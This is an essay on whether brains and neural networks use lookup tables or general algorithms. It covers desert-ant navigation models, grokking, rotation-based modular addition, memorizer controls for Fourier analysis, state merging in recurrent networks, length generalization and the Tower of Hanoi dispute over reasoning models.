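In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that brains must contain compact procedures, because an animal could meet far more situations than any brain could store. One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then walks straight back to its nest, even without landmarks. If an ant takes 100 steps, each in one of 36 directions, there are more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible paths. The ant cannot store the way home for each path, so it has to keep a running total of its movements.

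Gallistel and King conclude that the ant needs a read-write memory like a computer's, and that neuroscientists have not yet found a plausible mechanism for one. They criticize a 1997 neural network model of navigation because just one of its seven large arrays needs more than two billion connections, while an ant has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, replies that a later model by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues performs dead reckoning with 5,151 neurons and 5,187 connections. The model has a column of 100 memory cells for each of 36 compass directions. While the ant walks in one of these directions, the column for that direction receives signals. Each signal gives every inactive cell in the column a 5% chance of switching on, and cells that switch on stay on. The number of active cells roughly records how far the ant has gone that way.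 The network then combines the 36 totals into one overall direction, with an error of around 20 degrees, about the same as real ants'.

This reply is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary neurons could not do the task. It does not defend lookup tables, because Bernardet's network stores totals rather than paths. Mole stresses that making the network more precise or extending its range would require only a polynomial increase in size, whereas the number of possible paths grows exponentially. So Mole agrees with Gallistel and King that the ant computes its way home, but disagrees with them about what kind of memory this takes.

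The network is not a general algorithm for navigation either, because as a column fills up, fewer cells are left to switch on. If the chances are independent, about half of a column is on after 14 signals and 95% after 60, when it can barely register further distance. More elaborate procedures can also run on simulated neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Model of Mental Multiplication* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a network that multiplies small numbers by repeated addition and rules. This shows that neurons could multiply this way, but it doesn't establish that people's neurons do.

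### Levels and domains

If column addition is a table at one level and an algorithm at another, someone might conclude that the distinction depends entirely on how we describe a system. The Pentium seems to support this view. It divided with an algorithm that used a table, the table was a grid of logic gates, and each gate amounts to a tiny table. Even Blockhead follows an algorithm when it searches its stored conversations.

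But both descriptions can be true, because they concern different inputs. The pupil looks up the answer for pairs of digits, such as 7 and 8, and works it out for pairs of larger numbers, such as 47 and 38. The psychologists, by contrast, do disagree, because both sides are describing the same sum, 3 + 4. Anyone who claims that a system uses a table therefore has to specify which inputs have stored answers. The same applies to claims about the table-like parts that researchers have found in a language model's addition.

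The task usually determines the relevant level. Someone who asks whether Blockhead thinks about its replies wants to know how it gets from a remark to a reply, and at that level all the replies are stored. Blockhead does use an algorithm to find them, but that is irrelevant to this question.

Whether a procedure counts as a lookup table or a general algorithm also depends on the domain. A pupil could do column addition in base 1,000, treating three decimal digits as one. This requires a table of a million sums but adds six-digit numbers in two steps. In base 1,000,000, the table has a trillion entries, and one lookup is enough to add them. The procedure is then a complete lookup table for numbers of up to six digits, but with the same carrying rule it is a general algorithm for longer numbers.

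### Counting stored entries

As the modulus for addition increased, the table grew much faster than the program. The same comparison works for methods that contain small tables, if one counts the entries they store.

| Method | Stored entries | Effect of allowing longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 100 | None |
| Column addition in base 1,000 | 1,000,000 | None |
| SRT division, as on the Pentium | 2,048 | None |
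| Multiplication by quarter squares | 1,999 for three-digit numbers | About ten times as many per extra digit |
| Complete table of sums or products | 1,000,000 for three-digit numbers | 100 times as many per extra digit |

The quarter-square method uses the identity ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4. To multiply 7 by 4, a person looks up a quarter of 11² and a quarter of 3², both rounded down, and subtracts 2 from 30 to get 28. The table needs one entry for each possible sum of two numbers instead of one for each pair. Because the method is partly a table and partly a calculation, its table still grows with the range of numbers covered, but more slowly than a full multiplication table.

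The count should include only what a system stores before the input arrives. A pupil adding longer numbers needs more paper, and Bernardet's network needs more memory cells for longer journeys, but the paper and the cells hold intermediate results rather than answers prepared in advance.

This test works well when people know the mechanism. It separates column addition from a complete table, even though both contain memorized answers, and it explains why using base 1,000 makes no difference in principle. It does not measure correctness, since the faulty Pentium used the same number of cells as the repaired one. Like the comparison of program lengths, it needs more than a single finite list of answers. We know that another column would use the same 100 sums because we know the procedure for column addition. If nobody designed a system by hand, an investigator first has to find the parts it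 would reuse.

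## Small networks taken apart

Reused parts are easiest to look for in small neural networks trained on simple tasks. A network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can test them all in moments and learn what function it computes. The researcher can also read every weight and switch off any part to see which answers change. It is still hard to prove how the network gets its answers, even when the network is this small.

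### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in experiments on tables of this kind. In *Grokking*, they trained small transformers on part of an operation table, such as division modulo 97, and tested whether the networks could fill in the missing entries. The numbers were presented as arbitrary symbols, so the networks could learn how the numbers were related only from the entries in the table.

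Trained on half of the table, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing for the first 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to do as well on the held-out examples. Networks trained on less data took much longer to generalize. On a task about combining permutations, with training sets of 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical time by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried.

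Networks only ever memorized some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they did not generalize even when trained on 95% of the table. A very short program can produce that table, so training does not always find a short program when one exists. Networks did learn an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so having several cases in the rule did not always prevent generalization.

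### Adding by rotation

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 does not add and then subtract. It treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the clock with 113 hours, and adds by turning. The method has three steps:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** A full circle is 360 degrees, so each number is about 3.19 degrees further round than the one before. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle.
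2. **Add the two angles.** If A and B are the angles, the network combines their sines and cosines using two standard identities: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. **Read off the answer.** For each possible answer, with angle C, the network computes cos(A + B − C). This equals 1 if C is the same position on the circle as A + B, and is smaller otherwise. The answer with the highest score wins.

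For 60 + 70, the angles are about 191.2 and 223.0 degrees, which add up to 414.2. That is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. Going past the top of the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network needs no separate subtraction step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

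With only one circle, the right answer would barely win, scoring 1 against 0.998 for the numbers next to it. The network therefore uses five circles, on which each step forward is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adds up the scores. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but scores badly on others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6.

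Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several tests. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on held-out pairs. Removing the cosines' five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

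They also found that the network changed gradually on the inside. It first memorized the training pairs, then built up the rotation method alongside the memorized answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs jumped only in a third phase, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

Learning a rule and memorizing examples can overlap. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to fill in a table of scores for matching two short strings of letters. To each training answer they attached four random bits that no rule could predict, so the networks had to memorize them. With enough training examples, the networks got the whole score table right before they got the four bits right. They were apparently using the rule to answer the training examples before they had finished memorizing the bits.

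Researchers have found the rotation method in other networks too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in a network that receives the numbers as pictures and produces a picture of the answer. Large language models also use trigonometric methods for some additions. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task.

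Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, recovered rotations without looking for them. The method finds a few directions in the network's activity that are enough to do the task, then fits a linear operation to how activity along them changes when the sum goes up by one. In three networks trained on addition modulo 53, this operation became a set of rotations when the network grokked, with different frequencies in each network.

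Further training with weight decay made the networks more redundant. The part of their activity that mattered grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and they came to use nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies, although one would have been enough. Like the device with three adders that vote, a network with this redundancy may still give the same answers after one frequency is damaged. An investigator who removes one part at a time could therefore miss the method completely.

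### Why a method for one modulus counts as an algorithm

The network handles only one modulus, so it is a general algorithm in the strict sense only if the task is limited to that modulus. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition.

The network contains a lookup table because it can't compute the sine of a number's angle. It stores a separate row of values for each of the 113 numbers. Five sines and five cosines per number come to 1,130 values, and reading off the answer takes another 1,130. A complete table has 12,769 answers. Doubling the modulus would double the number of values stored in the rotation method but quadruple the size of the complete table. In this respect, the network resembles multiplication by quarter squares.

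Researchers still have good reason to call the method an algorithm. It works for any modulus if one divides the circle into that many parts, although a new network has to learn the new angles. For modulus 113, all 12,769 pairs go through the same steps, which is why training on 30% of them could be enough for the network to get the rest right.

The network also nearly meets Chalmers's demand for internal parts that correspond to the procedure's steps. The procedure requires the network to compute the sine and cosine of the summed angle at each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found these ten quantities in the activity of its neurons, and each explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the direction they examined for it.

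### When the analysis supplies the algorithm

Researchers find the rotations with Fourier analysis, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves. The choice of waves can hide an algorithm. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those researchers had used waves suited to addition.

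Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and the answer is 3. When the numbers are arranged in order of their exponents, the multiplication network uses only a few frequencies, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* finds that it adds exponents by rotation.

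An analysis can also make the opposite mistake and find an algorithm in a lookup table. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) tested this with a program that only memorizes. The program stores the sums modulo 113 of 3,830 pairs of numbers and gives the same default answer for the other 8,939 pairs. The default is right for 79 of those, or 0.88%.

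They then applied a filter that researchers could use to look for an addition algorithm. It keeps only the waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers, which is equivalent to replacing the memorizer's scores for each pair with the average over all 113 pairs that have the same sum. About 34 of those pairs are in the memorized set, and they all have the same correct answer. The other 79 or so contribute nothing, so the correct answer always has the highest average score. After filtering, the memorizer got 100% of the held-out pairs right.

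The program had not learned to add. The filter has to group pairs by their sum before averaging them, so the filter does the addition. Ginsberg made the same complaint about Nilsson's block-stacking robot, whose sensors did the work that its plan was supposed to do.

Other common tests also failed to show that the memorizer was memorizing. Removing the waves that depend on the sum reduced its accuracy on held-out pairs to zero, as one might expect if it used them to add. A slightly different memorizer, which adjusts each stored score for the number of training pairs with that answer, got every pair right with only a single frequency kept. So finding that a few frequencies are enough does not prove that a network uses a rotation method.

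Janati and colleagues also report results that do separate memorizers from trained networks:

| Test | Memorizer | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no filter | 31% right | At least 95% |
| All pairs, averaged over pairs with the same sum | 100% | 100% |
| All pairs, after removing the waves that depend on the sum | 30% | 1.3 to 1.5% |
| Held-out pairs, averaged only over other held-out pairs with the same sum | Chance | 98 to 100% |

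The third row fits the idea that damage to a shared step affects many answers. The memorizer keeps all its training answers when the waves are removed, because each has its own entry. The trained networks lose nearly all their answers, including those for pairs they saw in training. The last row comes from five networks shortly before their accuracy collapsed, which was the paper's main subject. Unlike the memorizer's scores, their scores for unseen pairs contained information about the sum.

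The control does not overturn the account that Nanda and colleagues gave, since their finished network answers held-out pairs correctly without any filter. It is more of a problem for claims that a network has learned an algorithm before its answers improve. After 3,000 steps, one of Janati's networks scored 95% on all pairs with the filter but only 0.3% on held-out pairs without it. Because the memorizer would pass the same test, the 95% score does not show that the network could already add and that something was hiding the ability.

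Nanda and colleagues dated their second phase partly with a measure that keeps only the key frequencies, and that measure may be open to the same doubt. Their other measure, which removes those frequencies, is safer evidence if it is applied to training pairs, because the removal would not hurt the performance of a network that had memorized those pairs.

### A missing row in an XOR table

In the grokking experiments, each training example gives the answer for one pair. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) asked whether a network can learn a table entry that no example shows. The task was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together according to a fixed rule. The main version used the three-way XOR rule, in which a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours hold an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells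 can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight rows.

Gray chose one pattern and never scored the network's predictions where that pattern occurred. But the network predicted four steps, using each prediction as input for the next, so a wrong prediction for that pattern caused errors at later positions that Gray did score.

With XOR, copying similar examples cannot give the hidden answer. Changing any one of the three cells reverses the answer, so the three most similar patterns all have the wrong one. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods fail in this case.

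Two-layer transformers sometimes succeeded, depending heavily on how Gray trained them. A run counted as a success if the network was at least 70% accurate on hidden patterns.

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| XOR, 1 of 8 rows hidden, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 1 of 8 rows hidden, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 rows hidden | 10 of 10 |
| The same, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1 before the next step | 1 of 10 |
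| The same, predicting only one step | 0 of 10 |

The 60 longer runs used the six rows that no network had recovered in 50 passes. The networks recovered four of those rows in every run, but they recovered the row for three 0s in only three runs of ten and the row for three 1s in four. In the five-cell experiment, one-step prediction gave 63% accuracy on hidden patterns, about the same as always guessing their most common output.

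This is good evidence that training can recover a missing answer from its consequences. Gray goes further and calls the result proof of "computation beyond interpolation". There is much weaker evidence that the trained network computes its answers rather than looking them up.

The missing entry is either 0 or 1, so there are only two possible tables. Gray used a constraint solver to show that data covering two steps always determine the hidden outputs, while data covering one step never do. So the training data rule out one of the two tables. A learner could find the other and then store all eight rows.

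Gray also fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two successful networks and took its form as confirmation that they compute XOR. The polynomial has a constant and seven terms, each a product of one or more of the three inputs. With eight adjustable coefficients for the eight rows of the truth table, it can fit any of the 256 possible rules exactly, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. The coefficients identify which function a network computes but not how it computes it, and Gray acknowledges that the claim is about the function and not about a unique circuit.

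Other tests located the computation within the network. A simple decoder could not recover the XOR answer after the first layer but recovered it 98% of the time after the second. The same result would occur if the first layer collected the three cells and the second looked up their row. Gray's proof that a transformer can implement any such rule uses this design. Its lookup table consists of eight neurons, each of which responds to one pattern and has a stored output.

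The lookup table has only eight rows, so it differs little from a calculation. A rule that applied XOR to 20 cells would be a better test, because its table would have 1,048,576 rows, while calculating the output would take only 19 two-input XOR steps.

Gray's other experiment has more parts that a network could reuse. Each problem chains two of seven operations on numbers from 0 to 63, and the network has to identify both operations from examples of their results. Gray held out one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. The network's accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 42%, ranging from 9% to 73%, while the best method based on similarity averaged 4%. But in the cases Gray tabulates, a program that estimated a table for each operation and then tried every pair scored over 99%. A few small tables can handle new combinations if a procedure combines them, just as the pupil can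 use 100 single-digit sums to add numbers of any length.

### Merging states

The networks so far have a fixed set of inputs, so they can't be tested on longer ones. A *recurrent* network can, because it reads one symbol at a time and updates the same set of internal values after each. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained such networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s was odd or even. The training strings had at most ten symbols, but some of the networks answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000.

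They treated the network as a finite automaton to see what had happened. Each distinct set of internal values counts as a state, and each new symbol moves the network from one state to another. Early in training, the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. A full tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states. The tree has the same structure as Block's tree of stored conversations, and it specifies no output for strings that extend past its last branch.

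After that, states began to merge. When two strings lead to the same state, the network processes whatever follows them in the same way. Once enough states had merged, every step led back to an existing state, and the network could process a string of any length. Its error fell suddenly on all lengths at once.

van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with the way training adjusts a network. Suppose two strings should have the same output and the network already gets one of them right. Similar internal values tend to produce similar outputs, so moving the other string's values closer to the first string's is a quick way to correct its answer. Their theory predicts that two states merge only if they call for the same output after every possible continuation, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. It also requires enough training data and small starting weights.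 Otherwise the network keeps its tree, fits the training strings perfectly and is no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

This is the clearest case of a lookup table turning into an algorithm. The merging is a kind of compression, but unlike the compressed tables for addition modulo 113, which only recover their original entries, the merged network gives correct answers that were never in the tree. The final automaton had many more states than the two it needed, but removing the duplicates left exactly the two-state automaton for odd and even.

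The claim about unlimited length goes beyond the tests, which stopped at 10,000 symbols. It depends on the merged states being exactly the same, because small differences could in principle build up over a very long string. Given a test at 1,000 times the training length, such differences are unlikely to matter much.

A bigger restriction is that the explanation covers only tasks that a fixed number of states can handle. This excludes multiplying two numbers of arbitrary length, since longer numbers need more memory. The explanation also applies poorly to transformers. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention pattern but no clear merging in the hidden layer, and transformers often fail on longer strings in this task.

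### Memorized and inferred probabilities

Training does not always move from memorizing to generalizing. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains. In each chain, the current state determines the probabilities of the next one, so a chain is a table of 100 probabilities. The network is given a sequence, but not which chain produced it, and predicts the next state.

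A network can do this well in two ways. It can store the tables for all its training chains, identify which one produced the sequence and use the stored probabilities. Or it can count what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence, which works for any chain. Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state appears. Gibson and colleagues found all four strategies in their networks, each with its own circuit.

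In the generalizing circuit, the first layer marks each position with the state that came before it. The second layer finds the positions where that earlier state matches the current one and averages what appears there. In the memorizing circuit, the second layer instead averages information from the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced one chain's summary with that of another, the network predicted according to the other chain's table, even though the input sequence had not changed.

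The memorizing circuit stores the training chains rather than individual sequences, so it also works on new sequences from those chains. It has a lookup table for each chain and calculates which one to use. On such sequences, this works better than estimating the probabilities from scratch, because recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer observations. The circuit fails on sequences from other chains.

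The number of training chains determined whether a network ended up memorizing or generalizing. Below about 94 chains, networks memorized. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, they learned to generalize but went back to memorizing with further training. Above 7,000, networks probably cannot store the chains reliably enough to go back to memorizing.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each of the two circuits. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down learning in the generalizing circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Whether a network contains a general method can therefore depend on how quickly it could have memorized the chains instead.

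### Morrison's criterion

All these studies look for the steps of a procedure inside a network. Morrison instead defines which algorithm a network implements by how fast it learns altered versions of its task.

In Morrison's experiment with 2x + 2, one network was faster at learning multiples of x + 1, such as 4x + 4, and the other was faster at learning functions that change only the multiplier, such as 4x + 2. Even by his own definition, the results do more to rule out algorithms than to identify them. He concludes that the first network does not implement 2x + 2, but says only that it "might" implement 2(x + 1).

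As Morrison admits, a drawback of the proposal is that the algorithm a network implements now depends on its learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights perform the same calculations on every input, yet they could count as implementing different algorithms if they would learn differently afterwards. Morrison argues that such consequences are less objectionable than they seem. But the definition also cannot cover a device that does not learn, such as the Pentium, whose division algorithm is better understood than that of almost any trained network.

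Learning speed may be more useful as a test than as a definition, but fast relearning on some altered tasks would not distinguish an algorithm from a table. Suppose a researcher takes a network trained to add modulo 113 and retrains it to give answers that are one higher. A network that uses rotation can rotate its result one more place. A network with a complete table can relabel the 113 possible outputs instead of changing all 12,769 entries, if its last layer translates stored answers into outputs.

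## Tests beyond the training range

Morrison's test retrains the network. A simpler test leaves the network unchanged and gives it inputs unlike any in its training data. This test of extrapolation requires only a list of questions and their correct answers, so researchers can use it even on networks whose internal workings nobody knows how to analyze.

Success on such a test can rule out a lookup table. Some of the recurrent networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained on strings of at most ten symbols could tell odd from even on strings of 10,000. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, far too many for any network to store. But success does not prove that the network has a general algorithm, because it might, like quus, give wrong answers at some greater length.

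Failure is harder to interpret, because every physical device fails on some inputs. A pocket calculator can't handle numbers with too many digits, and the program that subtracts 113 only once fails on large numbers even though it isn't a lookup table. Failing outside some range is therefore not enough to make a device a lookup table.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have the same problem with people. "The rat the cat chased escaped" is easy enough to understand, but most readers lose track of "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped", which has one more clause inside it. Noam Chomsky's 1965 book *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* explains this by distinguishing competence, the rule a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker manages under limits of memory, attention or time. On this view, English speakers have a rule for putting one clause inside another, and the rule can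 apply any number of times, but they lose track of the longer sentence because their memory is limited.

There is a rival explanation, which is that speakers have a different rule that allows one nested clause and no more. Both rules fit what people ordinarily say and understand. Three kinds of evidence would favour a limit on performance:

- **Errors follow a resource.** "The dog bit the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese" is longer than the difficult sentence but easy to follow. The number of unfinished clauses matters, not the number of words, as one would expect if people have to hold unfinished clauses in memory.
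- **Supplying the resource removes the errors.** A reader with a pencil can match the dog with "bit", the cat with "chased" and the rat with "escaped".
- **The same internal steps occur on both sides of the limit.** Nobody can yet check this in detail in a brain, but researchers sometimes can in a network.

Without such evidence, the distinction can excuse any failure. As Blockhead showed, lack of memory doesn't excuse a lookup table's failures, but a defender can always blame some other resource. Blaming a shortage is only worthwhile if the defender says in advance which resource is short and what the system would do with more of it.

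### A hole in the addition table

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks depend on training examples close to the question. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and held out the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. Then they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the remaining sums and tested it on the ones they had held out.

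Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on addition but left out a square block of sums from the grid of number pairs. The model was right near the edges of the square and wrong in the middle. When they instead removed 30% of the sums at random, it got all of the missing ones right, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the errors in the middle. Those errors also disappeared when the square was only ten numbers wide. They conclude that the model answered by relying on similar cases.

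They then trained GPT-2 to use a scratchpad, which means writing out each sum digit by digit before answering. The hole broke up into triangles, and the network could now add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, and every sum with this step was inside the missing square.

This failure looks more like column addition with some digit sums missing than like the absence of a rule. Two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 allow only 200 combinations, so a complete table would be small. Hu and colleagues say that a network follows a rule if it needs only a finite set of basic facts, which a training set of reasonable size could easily cover. The scratchpad network arguably meets that definition, but its training set happened to leave out some of the facts. They still count it as relying on cases because it did not work out the missing steps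 from the ones it had, as a pupil who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 can add a carried 1 to get 9.

The same researchers repeated the test in a grokking experiment with addition modulo 59. They removed a square that made up 8% of the table and trained five networks on the rest, and holes in accuracy appeared again. When trained on a random 80% of the table, the same kind of network reaches 100% accuracy. These results don't contradict the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found, because each test with a missing square trains a new network. It shows what training produces from those examples, not how an existing network gets its answers. Training apparently needs examples scattered over the whole table to produce a method that works everywhere.

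The hole nearly closed in a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9 for numbers below 700, leaving out a square 300 wide. The model got 97.5% of the sums in the square right, compared with 99.98% when the missing sums were random. They interpret the remaining gap as case-based reasoning over longer distances. However, a pair in the middle of the square is about 150 away from the nearest training example, and it is hard to see how a case that distant could supply an exact answer. Llama-2-7B also showed no clear hole in base 9, but the hole came back when the researchers wrote the digits 0 to 8 as the letters A to I. Whatever this model had learned about addition from its earlier training was partly tied to the familiar symbols.

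The last experiment by Hu and colleagues is the best example of a performance limit in a network. They gave GPT-3.5 a short program for column addition and trained it on 100 examples to quote each line and carry it out. The examples had at most five digits, but the model scored over 95% on sums of 12-digit numbers. They reported that models trained this way always chose the right step but made errors in basic operations, such as dropping two digits from the end of a list instead of one. These errors became more serious as the numbers got longer. The steps were the same inside and outside the training range, and people make similar slips when they copy long numbers.

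### Longer multiplications

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found a much sharper failure. They trained a version of GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to sizes such as three digits by three. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped steeply on larger ones. When they trained it on worked solutions instead, it was again nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed completely on larger ones. They also tested for grokking by training for 60 passes on the plain question-and-answer data, and saw no improvement on larger problems.

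Part of their explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets n steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it would complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. The same applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person, so this decline doesn't count against the model's competence.

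Occasional slips in single steps cannot explain a sudden drop in accuracy to almost zero at the edge of the training range. Multiplying one three-digit number by another takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit number takes twelve. A model that gets 99% of the smaller problems right would, with the same rate of slips per step, get nearly 99% of the larger ones right.

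Dziri and colleagues argue that the models matched pieces of each problem to pieces of worked solutions in their training data. The pieces needed for a test problem had appeared in training more often when the model got the answer right. This is only a correlation, and common pieces may also be easier. A test on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the model had not trained on, is more telling. Of the model's correct final answers, 82.3% followed working that contained at least one mistake, so the model cannot have got those answers by carrying out the written steps correctly.

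The models also learned partial rules. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digits depend mostly on the numbers' first digits. Models often got the first and last digits right even when the full answer was wrong, as one might expect of a heuristic ensemble, in which many partial rules combine to give the answer.

Gray presents the 2026 hidden-row experiment as a counterexample to the matching account, because no training example showed the missing row of the XOR table, so there was no piece to match. This is a fair objection to the claim that transformers can only match pieces. But the experiment is little evidence about multiplication, where the models had to combine many steps that they could mostly perform individually.

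### Shortcuts

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it cannot process a long string one symbol at a time, the way a finite automaton does. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) ask how a transformer can still imitate an automaton. They define a *shortcut* as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

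In one kind of shortcut, the network takes neighbouring symbols in pairs and computes how each pair would change each possible state. It then combines the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on, so a string of 100 symbols takes seven rounds instead of 100. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of reasonable size can do this for every finite automaton at any given length.

Some tasks have even shorter solutions. One layer is enough to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. It counts all the 1s at once and then converts the count to "odd" or "even". In the simplest construction, the conversion is a lookup table with one entry for each possible count. Strings of 100 symbols therefore need 101 entries, compared with about 10³⁰ for a table of the strings themselves.

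Under the definition alone, a giant lookup table of strings would also be a shortcut, since a network could store one in a few extremely wide layers. Liu and colleagues exclude such tables by allowing the width to grow only polynomially with the length of the string. In effect, they add a limit on program size to a definition about depth.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports experiments in which transformers with up to 16 layers were trained on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of the states right on new strings of the same length. Training used at most a million strings, so the networks could not have memorized every possible string. But the transformers' accuracy fell sharply on longer strings, while recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of 1s was odd or even remained perfect.

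Gray argues that failures on longer inputs come from how transformers represent positions, not from an inability to compute. Positions are part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training, so that the networks had seen every position in the test, accuracy on longer strings improved but didn't become perfect.

Another test kept the length the same and changed only the proportion of 1s. A million random strings of 100 symbols would probably include none with more than 75 ones. The networks did worse on strings with counts that were rare in training, as they would if they had learned the shortcut and its table of counts had missing entries. Unfamiliar positions can't explain this result, because the networks had seen every position in training.

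The failure also went away when the researchers changed the training so that the transformer wrote down the state after each symbol and attended mostly to recent symbols. It then stayed accurate on longer strings. The retrained network uses a different procedure, which updates a state instead of counting. The original network failed because its method worked only for common counts, not because it ran out of memory while updating a state.

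### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

A fixed number of layers cannot be enough for some automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as someone keeps rearranging them. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this exactly at every length in a single pass, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. If the classes do differ, such a network must fail at some length, however well it has been trained. It can still be accurate on strings of 100 symbols, as the trained networks were.

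Recurrent networks allow a more positive result, because they use the same weights for each symbol. If two automata with m and n states give the same outputs for every string shorter than m + n symbols, they agree on all strings. An automaton needs two states to tell odd from even. So if a network behaves exactly like an automaton with ten states and is right on all 4,095 strings of up to 11 symbols, it is right on strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe make a similar argument about their networks, whose states had merged into a finite automaton.

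Here a finite test proves that a procedure is general, but only after someone has looked inside the network and established that it has just ten states.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 the argument moved to reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The general solution is short: to move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. But solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

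The models solved small puzzles, did worse on medium ones and solved almost none of the large ones. Past a certain puzzle size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for much more. When the question included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers conclude that the models lack a generalizable ability to solve such problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had measured how much the models could write. Some answers stopped partway, with a note that the rest was left out to avoid excessive length. Another puzzle in the study, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote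 a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. He acknowledges that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and suggests that their estimates of how much they could write were wrong.

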